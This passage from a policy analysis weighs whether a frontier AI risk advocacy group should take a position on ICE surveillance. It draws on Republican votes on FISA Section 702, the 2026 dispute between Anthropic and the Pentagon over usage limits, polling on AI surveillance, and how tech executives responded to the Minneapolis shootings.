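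Moran's signature suggests that he separates advocacy he regards as foreign or subversive from worries about AI that he shares. That is reassuring for a domestic group with a conservative reputation. He may also care more about a group's funding and associations than about any one statement on ICE. His bill would give Homeland Security emergency powers, so he presumably trusts that department more than a critic of ICE would.

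Cruz has been wary of AI safety organisations for longer. Before January 2025, while Republicans were in the Senate minority, he asked the Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit, had registered as a foreign agent. According to ICNL's summary, the "political activities" he listed were co-hosting a San Francisco conference on frontier AI safety frameworks and answering the US government's requests for public comment. Both are ordinary work for a policy institute. *Who Is Funding the Riots*, published by the conservative advocacy group Eagle Forum, describes his plan to target the funding of unrest through a Stop FUNDERs Act, which would add rioting to the offences prosecutors can use in racketeering cases.

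Speaking out on ICE would probably do a frontier-risk group little harm with Cruz, because it has little goodwill from him to lose. Obernolte and Maloy are harder to predict. Neither signed Gooden's letter or appears on ICNL's list. Apart from their votes for the 2025 law, little in their records suggests how they would treat an AI group that criticised ICE. They may care less than Hawley, or may not have had a reason to say anything.

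### Republican votes to limit surveillance

Many of the same Republicans distrust government surveillance. Two measures that reached the House in April 2024 show how widespread that distrust was in the party.

The dispute over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is about what happens to Americans' messages after intelligence agencies collect them. Section 702 let the agencies target foreigners abroad without a court order for each one. If the National Security Agency is collecting the emails of a man in Istanbul and he writes to a cousin in Ohio, the cousin's messages end up in a database, where an FBI analyst can later search for her name without a warrant. An amendment by Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, would have required a warrant for most such searches. It failed on a 212 to 212 tie, according to The Record. Republicans voted for it 128 to 86, and Democrats voted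 against it 126 to 84.

Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, sponsored the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. Police generally need a warrant to get a suspect's location history from a phone company, but an agency can buy similar records from brokers who collect them through phone apps. The bill passed the House 219 to 199, with 123 Republicans and 96 Democrats in favour, but the Senate never voted on it.

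Both votes took place under Biden, when many Republicans believed the FBI had been spying on their side. The test under Trump came in 2026, when Section 702 was due to expire. In February Trump asked for what Cotton called a "simple, clean extension", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Demand for Clean US Spy Law Renewal Splits Top Lawmakers* (2026). Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, had said two months earlier that it was "important to get the warrant requirement", according to Bloomberg Government's *Embattled US Spy Law Up for Renewal Revives Call for Warrants* (2025).

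| Date and chamber | Question | Result | Republicans on the privacy side |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 12, 2024, House | Require a warrant to search for Americans' data | 212–212, failed | 128 |
| April 17, 2024, House | Stop agencies buying data to avoid a warrant | 219–199, passed | 123 |
| April 29, 2026, House | Renew Section 702 for three years without a warrant requirement | 235–191, passed | 22 |
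| June 5, 2026, Senate | Advance a three-year renewal | 47–52, failed | 7 |
| June 11, 2026, House | Extend Section 702 for three weeks | 198–218, failed | 19 |

In April, Republican defections defeated a five-year extension of FISA Section 702 and then an 18-month one, according to Michigan Public's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). The House then passed a three-year extension with 42 Democratic votes. Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026) reported that the bill included a ban on a Federal Reserve digital dollar. The next day, with no deal on reforms, Congress extended Section 702 for only another 45 days; the House vote was 261 to 111 (Michigan Public, 2026).

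Trump then picked Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no obvious intelligence background, as acting director of national intelligence. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the choice "blew up a bipartisan deal" for a three-year renewal that senior Democrats said had the votes to pass. The Washington Examiner's *Seven Republicans vote against FISA extension after bipartisan plan blows up* (2026) reports that Democrats voted against the extension on June 5 to protest the choice of Pulte, while the seven Republicans who joined them wanted protections for Americans. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) lists the seven as Hawley, Mike Lee, Rand Paul, Eric Schmitt, Rick Scott, John Kennedy and Tommy Tuberville. Cruz voted with the other Republicans to go ahead with the extension.

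Section 702 lapsed on June 12, but existing orders continue until they expire. After that, the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the top Democrats on the two intelligence committees, want to renew the law before the new Congress meets, possibly by attaching it to the annual defence bill. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who has fought for a warrant requirement for years, told Sledge that reform now had "a huge following on both sides of the aisle".

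Fewer House Republicans changed their minds than the drop from 128 to 22 suggests. In 2024 they could vote for a warrant requirement and still vote to renew the programme. In 2026 they had to choose between renewing it without a warrant requirement and letting it lapse, because Republican leaders refused to allow floor votes on meaningful reforms, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). Some who wanted a warrant requirement may also have accepted the digital dollar ban as a consolation. Even so, only about one House Republican in ten defied Trump on surveillance in April.

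### Whose privacy they want to protect

The Republican rebels mostly cited Americans' rights as their reason. "No warrant to protect Americans? No FISA," Lee wrote. In a statement quoted in NTD's *Senate Blocks Debate on Warrantless Spying Law*, Scott, who says the government has spied on him, objected to giving "the swamp" power over "law-abiding Americans". Thomas Massie of Kentucky demanded a warrant requirement "for US citizens", according to DeCamp's *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (2026).

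The legal argument for a warrant in Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* is similarly limited to searches for "U.S. persons", a category that includes citizens and permanent residents. The woman who gave her address to a California hospital is neither. A Republican can therefore demand a warrant before the FBI reads an American's email and support giving ICE the woman's address without contradiction.

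Davidson's bill is the more useful precedent for a frontier-risk group. It would have limited data purchases by every law enforcement agency, including ICE, and protected anyone the agency reasonably believed to be inside the United States. So 123 Republicans voted for a limit on ICE that covered even people in the country unlawfully, though they did so while Biden was president and the bill's supporters spoke of protecting Americans. Biggs and Davidson both voted for ICE's extra funding the following year, so their support for the bill did not mean they wanted a smaller ICE.

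Paul comes closest to applying the same suspicion to ICE. He voted against the 2025 law, though mainly because it raised the debt limit. As chairman of the Senate's Homeland Security committee, he called the head of ICE to testify after the Minneapolis shootings in January 2026, but the hearing was more about the use of force than about data. He may be an ally for a group that takes a position on ICE specifically, but he is only one senator.

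Hawley is the clearest example of a Republican who holds both views. On August 26, 2026, less than seven months after his letter about anti-ICE protests, he opened an investigation into Flock Safety, a company whose cameras read licence plates. Flock has more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states and records over 20 billion vehicle scans a month. "Congress never authorized the network your industry has built," he told its chief executive (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns*, 2026). He cited a Milwaukee officer who allegedly looked up his girlfriend's plate 124 times, and a Florida woman who spent 13 days in jail after investigators found the wrong car.

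Hawley (2026), in *Why I Am Investigating Flock*, compared the problem to the writs of assistance that let British customs officers search almost anywhere for smuggled goods. He wrote that the lawyer who fought the writs in 1761 had objected to "open-ended authority without any limiting rules", not to law enforcement. That argument would apply easily to an ICE officer with ELITE on a phone, but Hawley mentioned neither ICE nor immigration in the letter or the article. Local police had already been running Flock searches for ICE, some with "immigration" as the stated reason, according to 404 Media's *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network*.

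His omission may have been deliberate, and it left room for unlikely allies. On the same day, Bernie Sanders promised a bill against Flock and "AI mass surveillance". *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that two Arizona towns, one leaning Democratic and the other Republican, also dropped the company within three hours of each other. The Republican-leaning town, Cave Creek, objected that outside agencies could search its cameras' recordings. *Flock surveillance cameras raise constitutional questions, bipartisan US senators say* (News From The States, 2026) reports that senators of both parties told a hearing in September that the cameras might violate constitutional privacy rights. A frontier-risk group could join this campaign alongside the Republican sponsor of the main Senate AI bill.

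### What Republican voters think

Legislators also have to consider their voters. In July 2026 most Americans told Gallup that immigration was, on the whole, a good thing for the country, and a majority supported some path to citizenship. But Michigan Public's *Republican campaigns see immigration as a winning issue for midterms* (2026) reported that most Republicans favoured hiring more Border Patrol agents, deporting everyone without legal status and banning sanctuary cities. These answers are about immigration policy, and someone who wants mass deportation might still dislike ICE holding medical records.

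The parties have been closer together on surveillance. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 77% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats were very or somewhat concerned about how the government uses the data it collects about them. Biden was president then, and people tend to worry more about surveillance when the other party is in charge, so the gap may well have closed or reversed since.

Campaign spending suggests that Republican incumbents would rather avoid trouble over immigration than over government surveillance. From January to June 2026, Republicans and their allies ran nearly 300 ads that mentioned immigration, against 62 from Democrats. One, which cost more than $831,000, said that Massie "sides with these radical-left lunatics" on illegal immigration. He lost his primary to a Trump-endorsed challenger. Massie had fought with Trump over many things, so immigration may not have decided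 the race. But his defeat, despite his long record on the Fourth Amendment, is a warning to Republicans in safe seats, for whom a primary is the most dangerous election.

### How much each position might cost

The clearest test so far of a frontier-risk group naming ICE is a mild article by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI. In *AI Surveillance Should Scare Both Democrats and Republicans*, published by RealClearWire on February 19, 2026, he wrote that ICE's budget had tripled to nearly $30 billion and that much of it was paying for surveillance technology that tracks "U.S. citizens and non-citizens alike". He also criticised Palantir. But ICE was one of several examples, along with the Environmental Protection Agency monitoring its staff, and he said the problem mattered "wherever one may stand on illegal immigration". He did not call for cutting ICE's funding or ending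 any contract.

Five months later Steinhauser's group praised Moran's bill, and his article seems to have done no visible harm. This is weak evidence, because Moran may never have read the article and didn't need the group's permission to introduce a bill. Steinhauser is also a former Republican campaign strategist, and the same article by a progressive might have drawn a different response.

A group that took a general position on surveillance would probably lose the support of few Republican legislators. It would be on the same side as Lee, Paul, Jordan and Hawley, and its opponents would include senior Democrats as well as Republicans such as Cotton. Six of the seven Republican senators who blocked the renewal of Section 702 in June have terms that run beyond January 2027. The votes of any four of them would be enough for cloture on a frontier-risk bill, though only Hawley has led one.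 The risk is greater with the White House, since Trump wanted Section 702 renewed unchanged.

A position on ICE specifically would probably lose the group more Republican support, depending on what it demanded. Defunding ICE would reverse a vote that all five legislators cast, and Republicans could use that demand in a primary against anyone who worked with the group. A request for warrants or audits doesn't conflict with that vote, and resembles what Hawley wants from Flock. It could still lose the group some support, because Hawley and Banks have described opposition to ICE as the work of suspect donors, and a busy staffer may not distinguish a request for audits from a call to abolish the agency.

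In the illustrative model, silence left a bill at 0.90 of its baseline chance, and an ICE-specific position left it at 0.87. Suppose the middle option, a general position on surveillance, wins back half the goodwill that silence loses among progressives, loses no votes in Congress, and lowers the chance of a signature or override by 3%. The bill then has 0.95 × 1.00 × 0.97, or about 0.92, of its baseline chance, which is better than either alternative. The advantage over silence disappears if the chance of a signature or override falls by more than about 5%, or if progressive allies give no credit for a statement that leaves out ICE, since the result would then be 0.90 × 0.97, or about 0.87.

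## Anthropic's limits on surveillance and the Trump administration's response

The 3% loss at the signature stage was a guess about how the White House would react to a general position on surveillance. The administration's treatment of Anthropic is the best evidence for checking that guess. The company's rules restrict surveillance without naming ICE, and in February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. But Anthropic was a military supplier and had several other disputes with the administration, so surveillance may explain only part of the administration's response.

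### What the usage policy forbids

The dispute over law enforcement became public on September 17, 2025, when Semafor published *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025). The article reported that Anthropic had declined requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies and would not make an exception for tasks such as surveillance of US citizens. Its usage policy limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE could do with its Claude models, because all three conduct surveillance. Semafor's sources were two senior administration officials who spoke anonymously, and Anthropic declined to comment.

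Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* quotes Anthropic's policy at the time, which barred customers from using Claude to "track a person's physical location, emotional state, or communication without their consent". OpenAI's policy then prohibited only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals". If a contractor had wanted a model to search licence plate records and work out where a man with a deportation order was living, Anthropic's rule would have forbidden it without the man's consent, while OpenAI's would arguably have allowed it because ICE has legal authority to look for him.

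The officials worried that Anthropic was enforcing its policy selectively based on its politics, and that the policy's vague terms allowed this. One said the company was making a moral judgment about how law enforcement agencies do their jobs. The officials also had a practical complaint. In some cases Claude was the only leading model cleared for top secret work, so a contractor that Anthropic turned down might have had no alternative.

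They were right that the policy was vague, since it did not define domestic surveillance. The evidence that politics drove enforcement is weaker. Albergotti's article gives no example of Anthropic allowing one agency to do what it had refused another, and the limits were not new. An older version of Anthropic's policy ruled out "any law enforcement application", with some exceptions. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced simpler wording in August and said this "does not change what is allowed or prohibited". The new wording took effect two days before the Semafor article was published.

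The rules have since become more detailed. The late November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars customers from tracking people without their consent, including "through analysis of previously collected data". Customers also may not compile dossiers to surveil someone, or have Claude suggest whom to investigate, arrest or detain. An application like ELITE would break several of these rules if it ran on Claude. The rules protect people regardless of immigration status.

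Two other passages are less restrictive. Anthropic may sign contracts that adapt the restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the safeguards adequate. This gives the officials' complaint some substance, because the company decides which agencies get different terms. The policy also treats the use of Claude in decisions on immigration, asylum or citizenship status as high-risk instead of forbidding it. An asylum officer could use a recommendation from Claude if a qualified person reviewed it and the applicant knew that AI had helped produce it.

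OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, allow law enforcement uses that the company has reviewed and approved. In a separate statement of principles, OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance, which it defines to cover everyone in a government's jurisdiction, including people without legal status. But the definition targets "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, and a statute and a court ruling support much of ICE's use of Medicaid addresses, so the ban may not apply to it.

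### The break with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025, and Claude was the first model on the military's classified networks. By February 2026, the Pentagon wanted four leading AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which can kill without a human decision.

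The surveillance exception was much narrower than the company's usage policy because it covered only mass surveillance of Americans. It would not cover the woman who gave her address to a California hospital. Most of the Republicans who voted for warrant requirements made the same distinction.

A senior official told Axios that the two exceptions had large grey areas. The official argued that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier or risk having Claude unexpectedly block one. The official also said that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, in a way that implied disapproval, whether the military used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or discussing them with partners beyond routine technical matters.

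Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. A promise to obey the law would not have resolved the surveillance objection, because agencies can still lawfully buy the kind of location data that Davidson's bill covered, and a capable model could search millions of people's data at once.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of that month to accept his terms. He threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk" or force it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a law for national emergencies. The supply chain designation is meant to keep out suppliers that a foreign adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Chief executive Dario Amodei refused on February 26.

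The next day Trump told agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon assault on Anthropic sends shockwaves across Silicon Valley* reported. Hegseth also told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren, the department formally notified Anthropic on March 4. Anthropic sued the following week and had to go to two courts because the government had relied on two different laws.

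| Measure | What the courts did |
|---|---|
| Trump's ban on use by all agencies | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked it in August |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it in August |
| Designation under one law | Lin struck it down in August |
| Designation under another law | The federal appeals court in Washington upheld it in September, 2 to 1 |

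Lin ruled on August 27 that the designation before her was "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The appeals court rejected the retaliation claim on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of models with too many constraints shutting down during military operations (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

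The rest of the administration has been less hostile than the Pentagon. Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic-White House tensions ease, but AI firm still labeled a security 'risk'*, reported that relations with the White House had improved in early June, shortly before the Commerce Department imposed and then lifted export controls on two Anthropic models. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, wrote that the administration was "not entirely aligned" on the company. The military had by then found other suppliers. Its technology chief confirmed that 90% of its classified AI workload had left Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

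### Surveillance and the other grievances

Officials had reasons to dislike Anthropic before the Pentagon talks broke down. The company had opposed a proposed federal law to preempt state AI rules. In autumn 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI and crypto czar, accused it of trying to manipulate the government by "fearmongering" about AI. Amodei's remarks on Minnesota in January and Anthropic's election spending may have added to the ill will.

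Surveillance was central to the final break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, became public through one of the lawsuits. Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban (2026), in *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart*, described months of argument over the limits on domestic surveillance and AI-powered weapons. A person familiar with the talks told reporters that when Hegseth announced the designation, Michael was on the phone with Anthropic, suggesting that it allow analysis of some bulk data on Americans. If that is right, the two sides were still bargaining over surveillance when the talks ended.

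But OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon that same night, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, wrote that the deal allowed "all lawful use" and that Anthropic had rejected the same compromise. The digital rights group EFF argues that such a promise is weak because the government reads "applicable law" loosely enough to permit mass surveillance. If EFF is right, the Pentagon could accept a supplier that objected to surveillance in principle, as long as the government decided what counted as surveillance. Altman had told his staff that the dispute was really about "control".

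Officials may also have accepted from OpenAI what they would not accept from a company they already resented. Commercial rivalry may have made this worse. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had just agreed to the Pentagon's terms, wrote that "Anthropic hates Western civilization". Rivals gained from the break, but this doesn't show they caused it.

The two courts considered different laws, but they also disagreed about motive, so nobody can say with confidence how much of the punishment was for the limits. The most plausible reading is that the limits caused the contract to fail and older grievances made the response harsher. If Hegseth had only disliked Anthropic's terms, he could have cancelled the contract, but he tried to stop thousands of other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

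The officials hardly mentioned immigration in their complaints. The Semafor article names ICE only in a list with the FBI and the Secret Service, and it reports no complaint specific to deportations. During the Pentagon dispute, Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. None of the officials quoted in coverage of the dispute accused the company of obstructing immigration enforcement.

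Some of Anthropic's supporters linked its dispute with the Pentagon to immigration enforcement. On February 27 a coalition of tech workers' groups asked Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's demands and to disclose their contracts with "other repressive state agencies including DHS, CBP and ICE", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). CBP is Customs and Border Protection, which polices the border. Allies of a frontier-risk group that takes a general position could likewise link that position to ICE in terms the group did not choose.

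### Who took Anthropic's side

Two advocacy groups that later praised Moran's "kill switch" bill publicly sided with Anthropic. Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI joined the liberal watchdog Common Cause and the libertarian Young Americans for Liberty in a letter to ten committee leaders on February 26. In the letter, which Common Cause (2026) published, the groups asked Congress to question Hegseth about his "all lawful purposes" policy, obtain the companies' negotiating terms, and require regular reports on the AI the military uses in classified systems. They also quoted Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, who found it "hard to think of a more strategically unwise move".

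Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, signed a broader letter on March 5, published in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026). The signatories call the designation a "category error" and ask Congress to write its own rules for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. They include Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, and staff of two right-leaning think tanks, the R Street Institute and the Foundation for American Innovation. The heads of Public Citizen and the American Federation of Teachers also signed.

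Neither letter mentions immigration. That probably made the coalition easier to assemble, since a demand to end ICE's contracts would have put off some of the conservatives in it. Their support shows that a general position can attract the right even in a direct confrontation with Trump, but they had less to lose than legislators do. No sitting member of Congress signed the March letter, which said, without naming anyone, that members of both parties had raised concerns.

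Elizabeth Warren and George Whitesides, two sitting members of Congress who wrote to Hegseth, are Democrats. The Office of Representative Whitesides (2026) released a letter that criticised Hegseth's demand for "unrestricted" use and warned that it would sidestep protections for Americans' privacy. Moran later founded the AI safety caucus with Whitesides despite this criticism, though Republicans expect such criticism from Democrats.

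Americans for Responsible Innovation continued to seek Republican support. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for May surveyed 750 Republican voters, and 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems. Several questions presented oversight as Trump's idea. One described a plan he was considering for the government to test models for national security risks before release, and 77% supported it. The poll had no question on government surveillance. The group was apparently keeping its defence of Anthropic separate from its appeal to Trump's voters.

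### What the polls asked about surveillance

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for March, 76% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI tools "could enable unprecedented government surveillance of Americans' daily lives". Sharma (2026), in an opinion article for Common Dreams, wrote that 76% of Americans opposed letting the government force AI companies to give it unrestricted access to their technology for surveillance. The March poll contains no such question, and people can worry about AI-enabled surveillance and still want the government to have the tools.

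Morning Consult interviewed 2,200 adults for the poll from March 6 to 8. When asked what the government should do about a company that refuses to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, 41% chose negotiating limits, 12% chose requiring the company to allow those uses, and 16% chose banning it from doing business in the country. The other 31% were not sure. Asked whether the government should be allowed to use AI to track American citizens continuously, 62% said no and 24% said yes. The published results have no breakdown by party.

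In *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026), the group reported the 76% figure correctly and linked the poll to the Pentagon dispute. In the same piece, Carson said that the public "overwhelmingly supports limits" on domestic surveillance. When the poll asked directly about limits on the government's AI surveillance tools, 57% supported them and 26% opposed them, a clear majority but well short of three-quarters.

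Data for Progress (2026) did ask about forced access in a different poll, conducted on the same three days among 1,251 likely voters for the progressive group Demand Progress. Sharma may have confused the two polls, because 76% of independents in the Data for Progress poll opposed compelling companies to help analyse citizens' personal data.

| Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access? | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
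|---|---|---|---|---|
| To analyse citizens' personal data: no | 66% | 74% | 76% | 52% |
| To analyse citizens' personal data: yes | 29% | 23% | 17% | 40% |
| For military operations: no | 53% | 67% | 62% | 36% |
| For military operations: yes | 39% | 27% | 27% | 55% |

Republicans sided with Anthropic on personal data but with the Pentagon on military use. The sample included only about 500 Republicans, so the true share siding with Anthropic on personal data could be slightly under half. But the result fits their answers on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which only 17% of them wanted Congress to renew unchanged, as Trump had asked. A group that talks about Americans' data has a Republican audience, but it may lose part of that audience if it also talks about autonomous weapons.

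All these questions were about Americans or citizens. YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a June survey of 1,003 adult citizens, asked about specific agencies. It found that 31% thought technology companies should never share customers' data with ICE on request, against 16% for the FBI. Similar shares thought companies should always do so, 15% for ICE and 17% for the FBI. Naming ICE makes opposition stronger, and probably more partisan, so support for general limits is a poor guide to how Republicans would answer a question about ICE.

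### How far the case applies to a nonprofit

A frontier-risk group can't lose most of what Anthropic lost. It has no military contracts, and a supply chain designation wouldn't affect it because it supplies nothing. The appeals court's reasoning doesn't apply to it either, since no operation depends on a model the group could switch off. If that court was right about the government's motive, an advocacy group can learn little from the case about the consequences of criticism.

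Lin's finding is more worrying for such groups, because their views on AI safety resemble those for which she found the administration had punished Anthropic. The administration would need different tools against them, such as the foreign-agent investigations that Hawley and Gooden asked for. It could also stop inviting them to meetings, which a group would have trouble noticing or proving in court.

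Sacks's charge of fearmongering could also be made against frontier-risk groups, whose main work is warning about catastrophic risks. Trump attacked such warnings in his "HOAX" post. Staying silent about ICE would not protect these groups from such attacks. A group that the White House already regards as alarmist may have less goodwill to lose by speaking about surveillance than one on good terms with the administration.

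Anthropic also had more to bargain with than a nonprofit, which has no product that the government needs. The senior official who spoke to Axios admitted that competitors were "just behind" in specialised government work, which gave officials a reason to keep talking to the company. A nonprofit might escape the public attacks but still take longer to regain the government's favour.

If the White House reacted to a general position on surveillance as badly as to one on ICE, the loss at the signature stage of the illustrative model would rise from 3% to 8%. The bill would then have 0.95 × 1.00 × 0.92, or about 0.87, of its baseline chance, compared with 0.90 for silence. An 8% loss is probably too pessimistic for a nonprofit, since the two groups that defended Anthropic suffered no visible reprisal. But 3% now looks like the low end of the range, and silence becomes the better choice at a loss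 not much higher than that.

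## What AI company leaders said about ICE after the Minneapolis shootings

Officials hardly mentioned immigration in their dispute with Anthropic over surveillance. But a month before Trump banned the company's products, AI executives had to choose whether to criticise ICE and risk annoying the White House, or say nothing and face criticism from their own employees.

On January 7, 2026, an ICE agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old US citizen. On January 24, Border Patrol officers there killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old citizen who worked as an intensive care nurse at a veterans' hospital. Fortune (2026) counted it as the third shooting by a federal agent in the city that month. The Border Patrol is not part of ICE, but the public directed most of its anger over both deaths at ICE.

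### The ICEout.tech letter

An open letter from ICEout.tech, an anonymous group of tech workers, asked chief executives to cancel all company contracts with ICE, speak publicly against its violence, and call the White House to demand that ICE leave American cities. The letter, reproduced in Santa Cruz Works' *ICEout.tech*, mentions the killing of only one citizen, so the organisers probably wrote it before Pretti died.

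The organisers argued that such calls had worked before. In October 2025, after Trump threatened to send the National Guard to San Francisco, tech leaders phoned the White House and he backed down. He may have had other reasons, but the episode made it harder for executives to say they had no influence.

By January 26, more than 450 people from companies including Google, Meta, Amazon, Salesforce and OpenAI had signed a call for CEOs to condemn ICE, according to Axios' *Tech workers urge CEOs to condemn ICE* (2026). A day later, Semafor's *Silicon Valley divided over response to Minneapolis shootings* (2026) put the number above 800. That is a tiny share of those companies' employees, though some who agreed may have been afraid to sign.

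The letter did not mention Medicaid records, ELITE or surveillance of any kind. It is therefore better evidence of how people judge silence on ICE's violence than of how they would judge silence on its use of data, which has caused much less public outrage.

### What the executives said

On Monday, January 26, Transformer's *AI workers are speaking out about the Minnesota killing* reported that none of the main AI chief executives had commented publicly. Dario Amodei of Anthropic did so later that day. Bloomberg's *Amodei, Hoffman join tech workers decrying Minnesota violence* (Bang and Tang, 2026) reported that he posted a link to his new essay on the dangers of AI and wrote that "the horror we're seeing in Minnesota" made the essay's emphasis on democratic rights at home particularly relevant. He also told NBC News that Anthropic had no current contracts with ICE.

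Sam Altman of OpenAI told his staff in a leaked Slack message that "what's happening with ICE is going too far." According to *Sam Altman reportedly says ICE 'is going too far' while praising Trump* (Munis, 2026), he distinguished between deporting violent criminals and what was happening in Minneapolis. In replies to staff, he said he had spoken to administration officials that Monday, as he had in the autumn about San Francisco.

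| Executive | Where he said it | What he said | What he said about Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Post on X and television interview | "Horror" in Minnesota | Praised him for considering an independent investigation |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Message to staff, leaked | ICE is "going too far" | Called him "a very strong leader" |
| Tim Cook, Apple | Memo to staff, leaked | "Heartbroken"; called for de-escalation | Said they had had a good conversation |
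| Marc Benioff, Salesforce | Post on X | "Peace to All" | Nothing |

People of Color in Tech's *OpenAI, Anthropic, And Apple CEOs Condemn ICE Violence* (2026) describes the praise for Trump as a way of softening the criticism. The timing also made speaking safer, because the White House had already begun to scale back the operation when Amodei and Altman criticised it. Over the weekend Trump had accused Minnesota's Democratic leaders of "inciting insurrection", but on Monday he described productive talks with the governor and the mayor, and the Border Patrol commander in the city was expected to leave.

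Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company, Alphabet, had said nothing when Bang and Tang wrote. Elon Musk, unlike most other tech leaders, publicly supported the immigration agents. In Minnesota, more than 60 chief executives signed a letter that called for "immediate de-escalation" but did not ask ICE to leave.

CNBC contacted 550 executives to find out why most companies kept quiet, but only 34 replied (Munis, 2026, *As Big Tech CEOs speak up about violence in Minneapolis*). A third of respondents said the subject was not relevant to their business, and nearly 20%, or about six people, said they were worried about a backlash from the administration. One respondent wrote that "we do not view our silence as an endorsement" of the administration. The executives most afraid of a backlash may not have replied.

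A frontier-risk group would say something close to "Not relevant to our business" about immigration. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who studies how AI models work internally, made a related argument for staying out of politics. He wrote that he could usually do most good "as a non-partisan expert", so his bar for commenting was very high, but that Pretti's killing had met it. Some people who value their neutrality will speak out about a killing caught on video but may not do so about a data-sharing agreement.

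### Reactions and costs

The ICEout.tech organisers said they were encouraged by the responses from Anthropic and OpenAI, and criticised the leaders of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta for staying silent (Storyboard18, *Anthropic and OpenAI chiefs criticise ICE actions, express support for Trump*, 2026). They gave Altman credit even though he had written only to his staff and had praised the president. Cook's memo came out at about the same time, too late for the organisers to take into account. His silence had been harder to see as neutral because he attended a White House screening of a film about Melania Trump on the night Pretti died, which had already drawn harsh criticism (Oreskovic, *Minnesota tests Silicon Valley's business-as-usual attitude*, 2026).

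Inside OpenAI, Altman's message received hundreds of positive reactions. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said nothing about the shooting and posted about coding tools instead. He had been the largest donor to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., in the second half of 2025. Aidan Clark, who works on mathematics at OpenAI, wrote that he hoped the day's events would make Brockman reconsider his politics. But Clark also called Brockman "phenomenal" and said he would leave OpenAI only if he felt his work there was making the world worse.

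The administration's reaction is harder to establish, because coverage of the two statements quotes no official responding to them. Reuters' *Exclusive-Pentagon clashes with Anthropic over military AI use, sources say* (January 29, 2026) mentioned Amodei's "horror" remark, but none of its sources linked the remark to the stalled contract talks. Officials argued that companies' usage policies should not bind them, citing a Pentagon AI strategy memo dated January 9, more than two weeks before Amodei spoke.

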